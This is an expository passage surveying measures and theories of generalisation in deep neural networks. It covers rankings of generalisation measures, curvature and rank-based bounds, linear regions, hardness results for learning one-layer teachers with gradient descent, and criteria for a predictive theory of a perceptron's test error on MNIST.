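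This agreement confirms the calculation, but the calculation does not predict test error, because computing A requires the gradients for the test inputs throughout training. Running the trained network gives the same outputs, and counting the errors still requires the true labels. The identity also holds for a network trained on random labels, so it does not by itself explain why some networks generalise and others don't. An explanation would have to show, from the architecture and the data, why training produces a matrix A that carries the true pattern over to new inputs and suppresses the noise. This is possible in the kernel regime, because the kernel is known before training and A reduces to the classical formula for kernel regression.

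## Predicting test error from measurements on a trained network

It would be useful to know which of two trained networks has the lower test error, even if nobody can calculate the error itself. Norms, margins, curvature and PAC-Bayes bounds all provide what researchers call generalisation measures, which are numbers that one can compute from the trained weights and the training data. A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly by test error.

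### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. For the main experiment they chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, since otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap between training and test error.

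They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. τ is the average over all pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for random guessing. Without ties, τ = 0.5 means 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

A measure can reach a fairly high τ by tracking a single setting. One that depended only on network depth and was otherwise random would have had a τ of 0.36 here. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ among networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. They call this average Ψ, and it is only 0.11 for the depth-based measure.

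| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ | τ, only width varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.240 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.166 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.171 |
| Length of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.170 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.086 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.230 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.178 |
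| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.269 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.360 |

The spectral bound, which resembles the one by Bartlett and colleagues, put 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. This is partly because more dropout usually reduced the gap but was associated with larger spectral norms and a greater distance from the starting weights.

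The most successful measure, which ordered 74% of all pairs of networks correctly, is a form of sharpness, the opposite of flatness. It depends on how far one can shift the weights in the worst direction, each in proportion to its size, before the training error exceeds 10%. Proportional shifts also partly answer Dinh's objection to flatness, because they have the same effect on a ReLU unit before and after rescaling.

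Jiang and colleagues also checked whether a measure still gives information about the gap when up to two of the settings are known. For the least favourable choice of settings, sharpness removed 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap. For comparison, the true gap with 2 points of noise added removed 16.4%. So sharpness does more than reflect a single setting, but it leaves most of the differences between networks unexplained.

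### Every setting instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue against averaging a measure's results across networks in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. If a theory explains the effect of depth on some networks but gets it backwards on others, it is wrong somewhere, and we can't tell where from an average. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case.

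They trained thousands of networks, again mainly convolutional ones, on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN. Each test compares two combinations of settings that differ in only one setting, such as a depth of 2 or 3. Ten random starts for each combination give 100 pairs of networks, and the sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure changes in the opposite direction to the gap. They discarded comparisons in which the gap changed by less than the random variation between runs.

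Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. Most measures handled the size of the training set well, though some products of layer norms grew with more data in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found a similar failure in perceptrons. The measures did much worse with depth. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when the depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

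Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width remained after filtering for random variation. Extra width changed the gap so little in these overparameterised networks that there was usually nothing to predict. Jiang and colleagues had not removed such comparisons, which may partly explain the weak correlations in the last column of the table.

### Small changes in training

More recently, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether a measure stays constant when the test error does. They trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 on growing portions of Fashion-MNIST, using three settings that differed only in the optimiser or the learning rate. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm began at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it began at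 100,000 or more and fell by a factor of 10,000. The test error barely differed between the three settings.

The same cut in the learning rate also reversed how the path norm responded to wrong labels. Zhang and Louis suspect that different optimisers favour different solutions. In linear regression, at least, how a given norm of the solution changes with the amount of data depends on which norm the method minimises.

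One case is a fully-connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The inverse of its margin fell smoothly with more data under stochastic gradient descent but had a bump after about 1,000 examples under Adam, even though both versions generalised about equally well. The inverse margin failed less badly here than the path norm did in ResNet-50, but a single case cannot establish how fully-connected networks behave in general.

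A measure can be stable and still predict test error poorly. The number of weights is perfectly stable but predicts very little. One PAC-Bayes measure was much more stable than the path norm, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the network's test errors on them were very different.

Zhang and Louis had more success with the bound based on V, the probability that random weights fit the training data. They estimated V with a Gaussian process, a model that approximates very wide networks with random weights. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound was fairly close to the test error, ranked the datasets correctly and followed the decline in error as the amount of data increased. It needs no trained weights, so it is closer to an advance prediction than anything else in these comparisons. But this also means it gives the same value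 for every optimiser and learning rate. It can't capture feature learning either, so it is useful for ranking datasets, but not networks trained on the same data.

They also examined the terms of the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues separately. The term for the size of the compressed network hardly changed with the number of training examples. The bound tracked test error mainly because the compressed network's training error was large and tracked test error too. An uncompressed network that interpolates has zero training error, so its training error can't track test error in this way.

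### Later tests of curvature

Recent results on flatness are mixed. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a τ of 0.84 between the generalisation gap and a soft rank of the Fisher matrix, which approximates the Hessian of the loss. A soft rank counts the directions in which the curvature is well above a threshold λ, so a very sharply curved direction counts about as much as a moderately curved one. Approximations of the matrix that take less compute lowered τ to 0.78 and 0.68. The result suggests that the number of curved directions may matter more than the largest curvature.

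*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tests a classical estimate of the gap, which compares how much the gradients vary across training examples with the curvature. On a reduced version of MNIST, τ was −0.31 for small two-layer networks and −0.44 for small three-layer networks, so the estimate tended to rank the networks backwards. The correlation was high only when the networks had many weights per training example and were probably close to the kernel regime, where a network behaves almost like a linear model. The estimate may not work for networks whose hidden units learn.

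### Perceptrons of different widths

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a measure for fully-connected networks that takes account of what the hidden units have learned. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and under simplifying assumptions, their bound is

gap ≤ √( (1/n) · Σ (units in the layer + units in the layer before) · r ),

where the sum runs over the layers and r is the effective rank of the layer's inputs. This is roughly the number of directions in which the inputs vary enough to matter. A layer with thousands of units contributes little if its inputs vary in only a dozen directions. They call the precise version of the sum the Riemannian dimension.

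They trained perceptrons with nine hidden layers on MNIST and varied the width of most of the layers from 64 to 4,096 units.

| Width | Gap | Spectral bound | Riemannian dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05% | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 64 million |
| 128 | 1.87% | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 61 million |
| 256 | 1.91% | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 56 million |
| 512 | 1.86% | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 53 million |
| 1,024 | 2.15% | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 53 million |
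| 2,048 | 1.60% | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 50 million |
| 4,096 | 2.10% | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 48 million |

Li and Xu conclude that their measure, the Riemannian dimension, explains why overparameterisation helps. It falls with every increase in width, unlike most measures, but the generalisation gap does not fall with it. The Riemannian dimension puts 11 of the 21 pairs of networks in the right order, about as many as guessing would, and the spectral bound puts 13 in the right order. Neither count is strong evidence, because with 10,000 test images an error rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, so many of the differences in the table could be chance.

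On six residual networks of different depths, the new measure orders 13 of 15 pairs correctly, while predicting that the network with more weights has the smaller gap gets 14 right. The guarantee is still vacuous for the perceptrons, since 48 million divided by 60,000 is 800, whose square root is about 28, or 2,800 percentage points. The version that uses only the training data depends on a condition that Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

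In the widest perceptron, the effective rank of the first layer's input, the pixels, is 704. It is 2,048 and 1,009 for the inputs to the next two layers, then drops to 59 and 22. Training has left the inputs to the last layers varying in only 12 to 15 directions, little more than one per digit, although these layers have 4,096 units each.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

The units' activity shows more directly what the layers do. An activation pattern specifies which hidden units are on and which are off for one input. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, where the network computes a single function Ax + c. A network with K hidden units has at most 2ᴷ patterns, or about 10³⁰⁸ for the 784-512-512-10 network.

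Depth can multiply the number of linear regions. The function t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) makes one tent on the interval from 0 to 1, and feeding its output into a second copy gives two tents. Ten such layers of two units each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear regions, while a single hidden layer of 20 units gives at most 21. But this depends on the height of the tents. If the first tent reaches only 0.4, its output never crosses the next layer's threshold at ½, and that layer adds no new regions.

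Random weights rarely produce tents that line up so well. Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions on the random starting weights, the average number of patterns grows no faster than the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. For one input and 20 units, that means roughly 20 pieces instead of 1,024. In their experiments, the count stayed near this level during training, even when the network had to memorise its examples.

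For 784 inputs, the limit on the number of regions is larger than 2¹⁰²⁴, so it gives no information about the whole space of images. It is informative for small slices of that space, such as the straight line between two images. If networks that memorise have about as many regions as others, the number of regions cannot explain why some networks generalise.

Different regions can also compute practically the same function. In *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021) take the linear function that the network computes around each training input and apply it to all the other training inputs. The similarity of two functions is the share of inputs that they classify the same way. They calculate an entropy in bits from the table of all similarities. If every linear function gives the same answers, the entropy is 0. If half the inputs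 have one function, the other half have another, and the two functions agree on half of all inputs, the entropy is 0.81 bits. The maximum is one bit per hidden unit, but units that switch on and off together keep the actual value far lower, even in very large networks.

Szymanski and colleagues wanted a measure that met three conditions Neyshabur and colleagues set out in 2017. It should be lower for networks trained on true labels than for those trained on random ones, be able to fall as the network grows, and follow the test error among networks that fit all their training data. Szymanski and colleagues say theirs is the first to meet all three, but they do not derive a bound on the test error from it.

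Activation patterns also determine the number of independent directions in which small changes to the weights can shift the outputs on a given set of inputs. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) studies this number. If all 60,000 MNIST images had the same activation pattern, the network would act on them as one linear function with 10 × 785 = 7,850 coefficients. Small changes to its 669,706 weights could then shift the 600,000 outputs in at most 7,850 independent directions.

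Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, except for a negligible set of weights, the activation patterns determine this number. Rescaling or reordering the units does not change it. In their experiments on MNIST it fell during training, though it could stay at its maximum for heavily corrupted or random inputs. The fall is a clear example of training simplifying a network without an explicit penalty on complexity. They suggest that such a number could lead to a bound on the gap, but have not proved one.

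### Where a perceptron sorts images into classes

Davel and colleagues studied individual units in ReLU perceptrons trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a trained MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, most units in the first two layers were active for some images of several classes. In deeper layers, each unit was active for almost all images of a class or for none.

To measure this change, they counted the activation patterns that the images of one class produce in one layer. If a share pᵢ of the images has pattern i, the layer's perplexity for that class is

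exp( −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ ).

It is 1 if all the images share a pattern and 2 if they split evenly between two patterns. If every image has its own pattern, it equals the number of images, which is about 1,000 per class in the test sets used here.

In large enough networks, perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the later ones. The drop was sharp, especially in wide networks, and somewhat more gradual for Fashion-MNIST. Adding layers did not make the drop more gradual, because the extra layers passed on a pattern that already identified the class. In networks that were too narrow, perplexity was lower in the early layers and test error was higher. The narrow layers had not run out of patterns, since even 20 units have about a million possible ones. Wide networks seem to keep images apart for longer before grouping them.

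Davel and colleagues then treated each unit as a classifier in its own right, in two ways:

- The discrete classifier uses only whether the unit is on. If a unit is on for 90% of the training images of sandals and 10% of those of shirts, finding it on favours "sandal" by nine to one.
- The continuous classifier uses the sum z that enters the unit and compares it with the values of z for the training images of each class.

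Each classifier combined all the units of a layer by multiplying their probabilities, as if the units were independent. In the later layers of a Fashion-MNIST network with six hidden layers, the discrete and continuous classifiers were about equally accurate on new images, and both came close to the network's own accuracy. In the first layer, combining both kinds of information worked better than using either alone. Early in training, the continuous classifier was much worse than the discrete one. Networks with S-shaped units instead of ReLUs behaved similarly.

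These findings match the effective ranks Li and Xu measured. They show that a perceptron does most of its sorting in a few early layers and that the switches alone contain nearly all the information needed, but not why the sorting works on images the network has not seen. Davel and colleagues computed perplexity on test images grouped by their true class, so it can be near 1 in the late layers only if most new images already end up with the right group. They state that they do not directly relate their view of the network to its ability to generalise, though they suspect that this ability comes from the cooperation of general and specific units.

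Davel's conditions for perfect classification concern activation gaps, the differences between a unit's activations for examples of different classes. In later experiments with wrong labels, Davel's group found that perceptrons tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first and to use different parts of the network for different kinds of examples. It also found that the distance from a training image to the decision boundary predicts generalisation poorly, unless one measures it only along the directions in which the data vary most.

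### Changing a measure but not the network's answers

One can raise the path norm of a ReLU perceptron as much as one likes without changing its test error. This counts against the idea that a small path norm causes low test error, since raising the norm should then do harm. For example, one can add two identical units to the last hidden layer, each with incoming weights 3 and −4 and a bias of 2, and give one an outgoing weight of 100 and the other −100. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the scores, margins and test error stay the same. If the network has only one hidden layer, the path norm rises by 2 · 100 · (3 + 4 + 2) = 1,800. Sharpness rises too, because a 1% change in one of the two outgoing weights now shifts the output by as much as the unit's activation.

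Zhang and Louis prove that the weights can be made to grow throughout training without changing the function the network computes. Their theorem covers networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number, which is roughly true of many networks with normalisation layers but not of a plain ReLU perceptron. They let the learning rate grow as α^(−2t), where t is the number of steps and α is slightly below 1, and adjust the weight decay to match. At every step, the weights are then α^(−t) times those of the ordinary run. With α = 0.9999, they are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps. A measure that grows with the size of the weights is therefore much larger than in the ordinary run, although the test error is identical.

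Low values of these measures are therefore not necessary for low test error. When the two occur together, it is because ordinary training produces both. Dziugaite and colleagues make the same point about the maximum-margin linear classifier. The length of its weight vector appears in a valid bound on its error, but is useful there only because the training method and the data together determined it. They also warn against demanding too much of such a measure, since it can still predict well as long as nobody interferes with the weights.

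A better test of whether a measure affects test error would be to change the measure through training, for instance by adding it to the loss as a penalty. Jiang and colleagues explain why the results are hard to interpret. The penalty may make training fail. If it brings no improvement, gradient descent may already have been keeping the measure low, and that bias can't be switched off for comparison.

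## What an explanation would have to achieve

As the path norm shows, a measure that usually falls with the test error may not be what causes it to fall. An explanation also needs an assumption about the data, because David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that the network and its training are not enough by themselves.

When each input in a finite set is labelled 0 or 1, any training method has an error of exactly 50% on the inputs outside its training set, averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight. This is because fixing the training labels leaves every labelling of the other inputs equally likely, so any prediction for an unseen input is correct in half of them.

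Suppose a learner must label strings of three bits, and the training set contains 000, 001 and 010 with label 0, and 011 and 101 with label 1. The majority rule, which outputs the more common bit, fits all five examples and gives 0, 1 and 1 for the remaining strings 100, 110 and 111. It is one of eight functions that fit the examples, one for each way of labelling the remaining strings. A learner that uses the majority rule makes no errors on those strings if that is the true function, one error for three of the other functions, two errors for another three and three errors for the last. Its average over the eight functions is 1.5 errors. A learner that gives the opposite answers, 1, 0 and 0, has the same average.

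Nearly all possible labellings of a dataset look like coin tosses, and real tasks are not drawn evenly from them. Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning must rely on features shared by all the datasets on which it succeeds. Explaining why the digit network generalises therefore requires identifying a property that the true labels have and most labellings lack, and showing that training favours functions with this property. It must also be possible to check for the property without training a perceptron, because the explanation would be circular if the property were just that perceptrons can learn the labels.

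### A small teacher is not enough

The theorems about randomly chosen fitting networks assume that a small teacher network produced the labels. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) showed that this assumption is too weak for gradient descent. In that paper, the teachers have one hidden layer, the inputs are normally distributed and the labels contain no noise.

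To build such a teacher, choose k entries of the input, where k is even for ReLUs. The teacher has one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ ways to put a plus or minus sign in front of these entries. The unit adds up the signed entries, divides by √k and applies the ReLU. Its outgoing weight is the product of its signs. For k = 2 the four units add up to

f(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|) / √2,

which is positive if the two entries have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. For any k, reversing the sign of one relevant entry reverses the sign of the output.

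If two teachers use different sets of k entries, some entry affects one teacher's output but not the other's. Flipping that entry's sign therefore flips the sign of the product of their outputs. Both signs are equally likely, so the product averages to zero and the teachers are orthogonal.

With squared loss, the labels y affect the gradient only through averages of y·g(x), where g(x) is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. If g and the teachers' outputs are scaled to mean square 1, the squares of these averages sum to at most 1 over all teachers, because the teachers are orthogonal. At most 1/τ² teachers can therefore produce an average larger than τ in absolute value. For the others, an estimate accurate only to within τ can't distinguish the average from zero.

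With 784 inputs and k = 8, the teacher has 256 hidden units, and there are 3.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose the eight entries. An average over 60,000 examples is accurate to about 0.004, so each weight's derivative can reveal at most about 60,000 of the possible teachers. The two-class network has 665,089 weights, and 20 passes through the examples in batches of 128 take 9,380 steps. Even if every step used all the examples and every derivative revealed different teachers, training would reveal about one in 9,000 of the possible teachers.

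Yet specifying the eight entries takes only 62 bits. If someone searched the whole list for a teacher whose outputs have the right sign on all 60,000 examples, with 95% confidence that teacher's outputs would have the wrong sign on at most 0.08% of new ones. The examples contain more than enough information, but gradient descent can't extract it in a reasonable time.

The theorem holds for any trained network, including very wide ones in the kernel regime. It treats gradient descent as receiving averages with small, possibly unfavourable errors. The theorem does not formally cover stochastic gradient descent, which handles examples individually. Goel and colleagues explain that stochastic gradient descent can be set up to imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so an unconditional lower bound for it would prove P ≠ NP.

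Their result does not depend on any unproven assumption. This has mattered more since October 2026, when algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Hundreds of lower bounds in computer science relied on it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

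Other hardness results for ReLU networks depend on cryptographic assumptions instead. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the difficulty to every polynomial-time method, again for normally distributed inputs. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026), which appeared after the refutation, covers noise-free labels from networks with two hidden layers. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.

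The problem remains even if the teacher network need not fit the labels exactly. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) allows arbitrary labels and requires only predictions nearly as good as those of the best single ReLU. It shows that methods that learn from approximate averages still need a number of queries exponential in some power of the input dimension.

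All these results concern the worst teachers of a given size. Gradient descent provably learns some other teachers, such as those whose hidden units have weight vectors close enough to perpendicular. In the hard examples, any seven of the eight relevant entries give no information about the sign of the output. In images of digits, however, even single pixels carry information. For example, ink in the centre is evidence against a 0. An explanation therefore has to assume both that the rule is simple and that parts of it correlate with the labels strongly enough for gradient descent to pick them up.

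### Shuffling the pixels

A ReLU perceptron learns equally well when images lack locality, the tendency of neighbouring pixels to belong to the same stroke or object. Locality therefore can't explain the perceptron's success, even though it distinguishes images from random inputs.

Suppose we reorder the pixels of all training and test images in the same random way. Each image x becomes Px, where P is a permutation matrix. If we also replace the first layer's starting weights W₁ with W₁Pᵀ, the hidden units receive the same sums, since W₁Pᵀ·Px = W₁x. The first layer's gradient is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where δ lists the error signals at the hidden units. For the shuffled images these terms become δxᵀPᵀ, so the updated weights are still those of the original run multiplied by Pᵀ. The two runs therefore give the same outputs after every step. If the first layer's starting weights are independent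 and identically distributed, W₁Pᵀ has the same distribution as W₁, so the expected test error is the same for all 784! (about 10¹⁹³⁰) orders of the pixels.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that this argument also covers Adam. For stochastic gradient descent with normally distributed starting weights, P can be any rotation, which can turn every pixel into a mixture of all the others. The distribution of the trained network's answers therefore depends only on the labels and the inner products between images, so any property of the images that matters must be computable from those inner products.

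A rotation-symmetric method can need many examples to learn a simple task. In one such task, each input has d entries, of which one is +1 or −1 and the rest are 0, and the label is the sign of the non-zero entry. If a new input's non-zero entry is in a position that did not occur in training, the input has inner product zero with every training input, whatever the entry's sign, so the method can only guess the label. With 784 entries and 392 training examples, at least half of the positions are missing from the training data, so the expected error is at least 25%. A convolutional network that applies one weight at every position and adds up the results needs only one example.

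Li and colleagues prove a larger difference for normally distributed inputs labelled by whether the first or second half of the entries has the larger sum of squares. The perceptron needs on the order of d² examples, whatever its width, depth or learning-rate schedule, while a fixed number is enough for a convolutional network. For networks trained with Adam, they prove a smaller difference on another task, where the perceptron needs on the order of d examples and a fixed number is again enough for the convolutional network. A wide enough perceptron can compute anything the convolutional network can, so the difference comes from training and not from what the networks can represent.

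Locality may well explain much of the small Inception network's lead over the perceptrons on CIFAR-10, but it does not explain the perceptrons' own performance. Its indirect effects can still matter. For example, whole groups of pixels vary together, and shuffling the pixels preserves these correlations.

The symmetry also makes the hardness result stronger. A hardness result for a family of teachers can hold even if some members are easy. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a hardness result for a single fixed function must depend on the algorithm and the model, because a method could learn that function by always returning it. For a perceptron with independent, identically distributed starting weights and normal inputs, no choice of eight entries is easier than any other, so a low success rate over the whole family applies to each member.

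### Simple functions and natural data

What "simple" means is an open question. Simon and colleagues name several kinds of complexity that training might minimise among functions with low loss, including the length of the shortest program that computes the function (Kolmogorov complexity), the size of the smallest circuit that computes it, and a norm of the weights. They also ask in which settings training would minimise such a measure exactly.

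The arguments above rule out exact minimisation of program length as an explanation. The eight-entry teacher has a very short program, so a method that always returned the shortest fitting program would find it. Stochastic gradient descent from normal weights also learns the digit task equally well with or without a random rotation of the 784 pixels, even though the rotation has 306,936 independent angles and so probably makes the shortest program far longer. Rotating the inputs does not change the variation norm, so the rotation result does not rule it out as an explanation, but neither does it show whether digits have a small variation norm.

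A separate question on Simon and colleagues' list is what a theory of natural data would look like. They suspect that networks learn mostly from a small set of statistics, and ask which ones, and whether these differ between networks and between stages of training. Several descriptions are available:

- In many classes of images, the strength of the variation falls off as a power law from the strongest patterns to the weakest. In its rotation-invariant form, as the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance, this is something a perceptron could use. But the same images with random labels have the same eigenvalues, so a theory must add how the labels relate to the patterns.
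- The images may lie near a curved surface of low dimension, called a manifold. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that learning one-hidden-layer ReLU networks can remain hard for such inputs. Low dimension therefore needs a companion assumption about the manifold or the labels.
- Large features may consist of smaller ones, as a digit consists of strokes. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* models this with probabilistic grammars and shows that the number of examples needed to learn them grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data. That result is about diffusion models, which generate data. The thesis also shows that very wide convolutional networks can exploit local rules, which shuffled pixels would hide from them.

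None of these is yet a description of MNIST from which someone could calculate a perceptron's error.

### Guarantees or predictions

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a theory that predicts test error. The predicted error should change as the true error does with the complexity of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the optimisation algorithm. It should also be close to the true error, efficient to compute and rigorously derived.

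They compared 19 architectures on five image datasets in over 1,000 experiments. Their own bound uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. They judge that it accounts for the data, training set size and architecture, and that it is reasonably close to the true error. The results on its efficiency and rigour are promising but inconclusive. The bound cannot capture the choice of optimiser or the effect of width.

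The seven requirements are a good standard for predictions, but a method can meet them all without explaining why a network generalises. One such method is to set aside some of the training images and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the network's errors on them. The resulting estimate is close and rigorous, takes little compute, and responds to every change in the data, the network and the optimiser.

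Simon and colleagues want a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that is fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. To be fundamental, the theory can't use the held-out images, because it must start from a first-principles description of training and eventually derive any assumptions about the weights. To be comprehensive, it must also describe the training process and the hidden units.

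The two lists conflict most over rigour. Valle-Pérez and Louis want a theorem whose assumptions hold where people apply it. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds, and accept well-tested approximations. A worst-case bound must hold for every source of data that meets its assumptions, while an average-case prediction gives the typical error for one kind of data and can be too high or too low.

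The average-case demand is more sensible for the digit network. Gastpar and colleagues' theorem shows that a guarantee can't be tight for all sources and training methods if it assumes only that the examples are independent draws from one source. A tighter guarantee needs an assumption about handwriting, and people can test that assumption but not prove it. Anyone who needs a guarantee can already get one by testing the network on held-out images.

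Approximate predictions have the weakness that their failures are easier to excuse. A "humble" theory comes with stated limits, and Simon and colleagues expect theirs to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases. A perceptron with two hidden layers could be one of these cases, but that limit would have to be part of the theory before anyone runs the experiment.

### A test for the digit network

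For the 784-512-512-10 network, a theory could use the layer sizes, the distribution of starting weights, the loss, the optimiser with its batch size and learning rate, and the stopping rule. It could also use a short list of statistics from the training images and their labels, such as the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance and the strength of the labels along each eigenvector. It could not use trained weights, errors on held-out images or a simulation of the training run. The list of statistics would have to be the same for every curve, and any adjustable constants would have to come from another dataset, such as Fashion-MNIST.

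Before anyone trains the networks, the theory would have to produce four curves for the error on correctly labelled new images:

| What varies | Range | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 600 to 60,000 | Error often falls as a power of the number of examples |
| Units per hidden layer | 8 to 4,096 | Error keeps falling after the network fits, then nearly levels off |
| Hidden layers | 1 to 20 | Error falls, then levels off |
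| Share of random labels | 0 to 100% | Error ends at 90%, the level of guessing |

Predicting the curve for data size requires knowing its exponent. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that this exponent depends mainly on the dataset, but according to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet predict such exponents reliably in realistic settings.

The width curve depends on how the initial weights scale with width, so the theory should produce a curve for each scaling. If the output weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, very wide networks approach the kernel regime, but if they shrink as one over the width, the hidden units keep learning. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference using a student network with 200 hidden units and a teacher with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. When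 they multiplied it by 30, the hidden weights hardly moved, although the loss fell.

The predictions would also have to be accurate. A prediction of 3% for a network with an error of 1.6% would be far better than the PAC-Bayes bounds that don't use a trained prior. But it would be too coarse for the width curve, where many differences in error between widths are a fraction of a percentage point. Measuring those differences reliably would take repeated training runs and more than 10,000 test images.

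Matching the curves would show that the theory can predict generalisation. To show that it also explains generalisation, someone would have to change the supposed cause and compare the results. Shuffling the pixels should not change the error the theory predicts for the perceptron, but it should raise the error predicted for a convolutional network. If normally distributed inputs replace the images and the sign of an eight-entry teacher's output replaces the digit labels, the theory should predict an error close to that of guessing, even though 62 bits are enough to pick out the rule.
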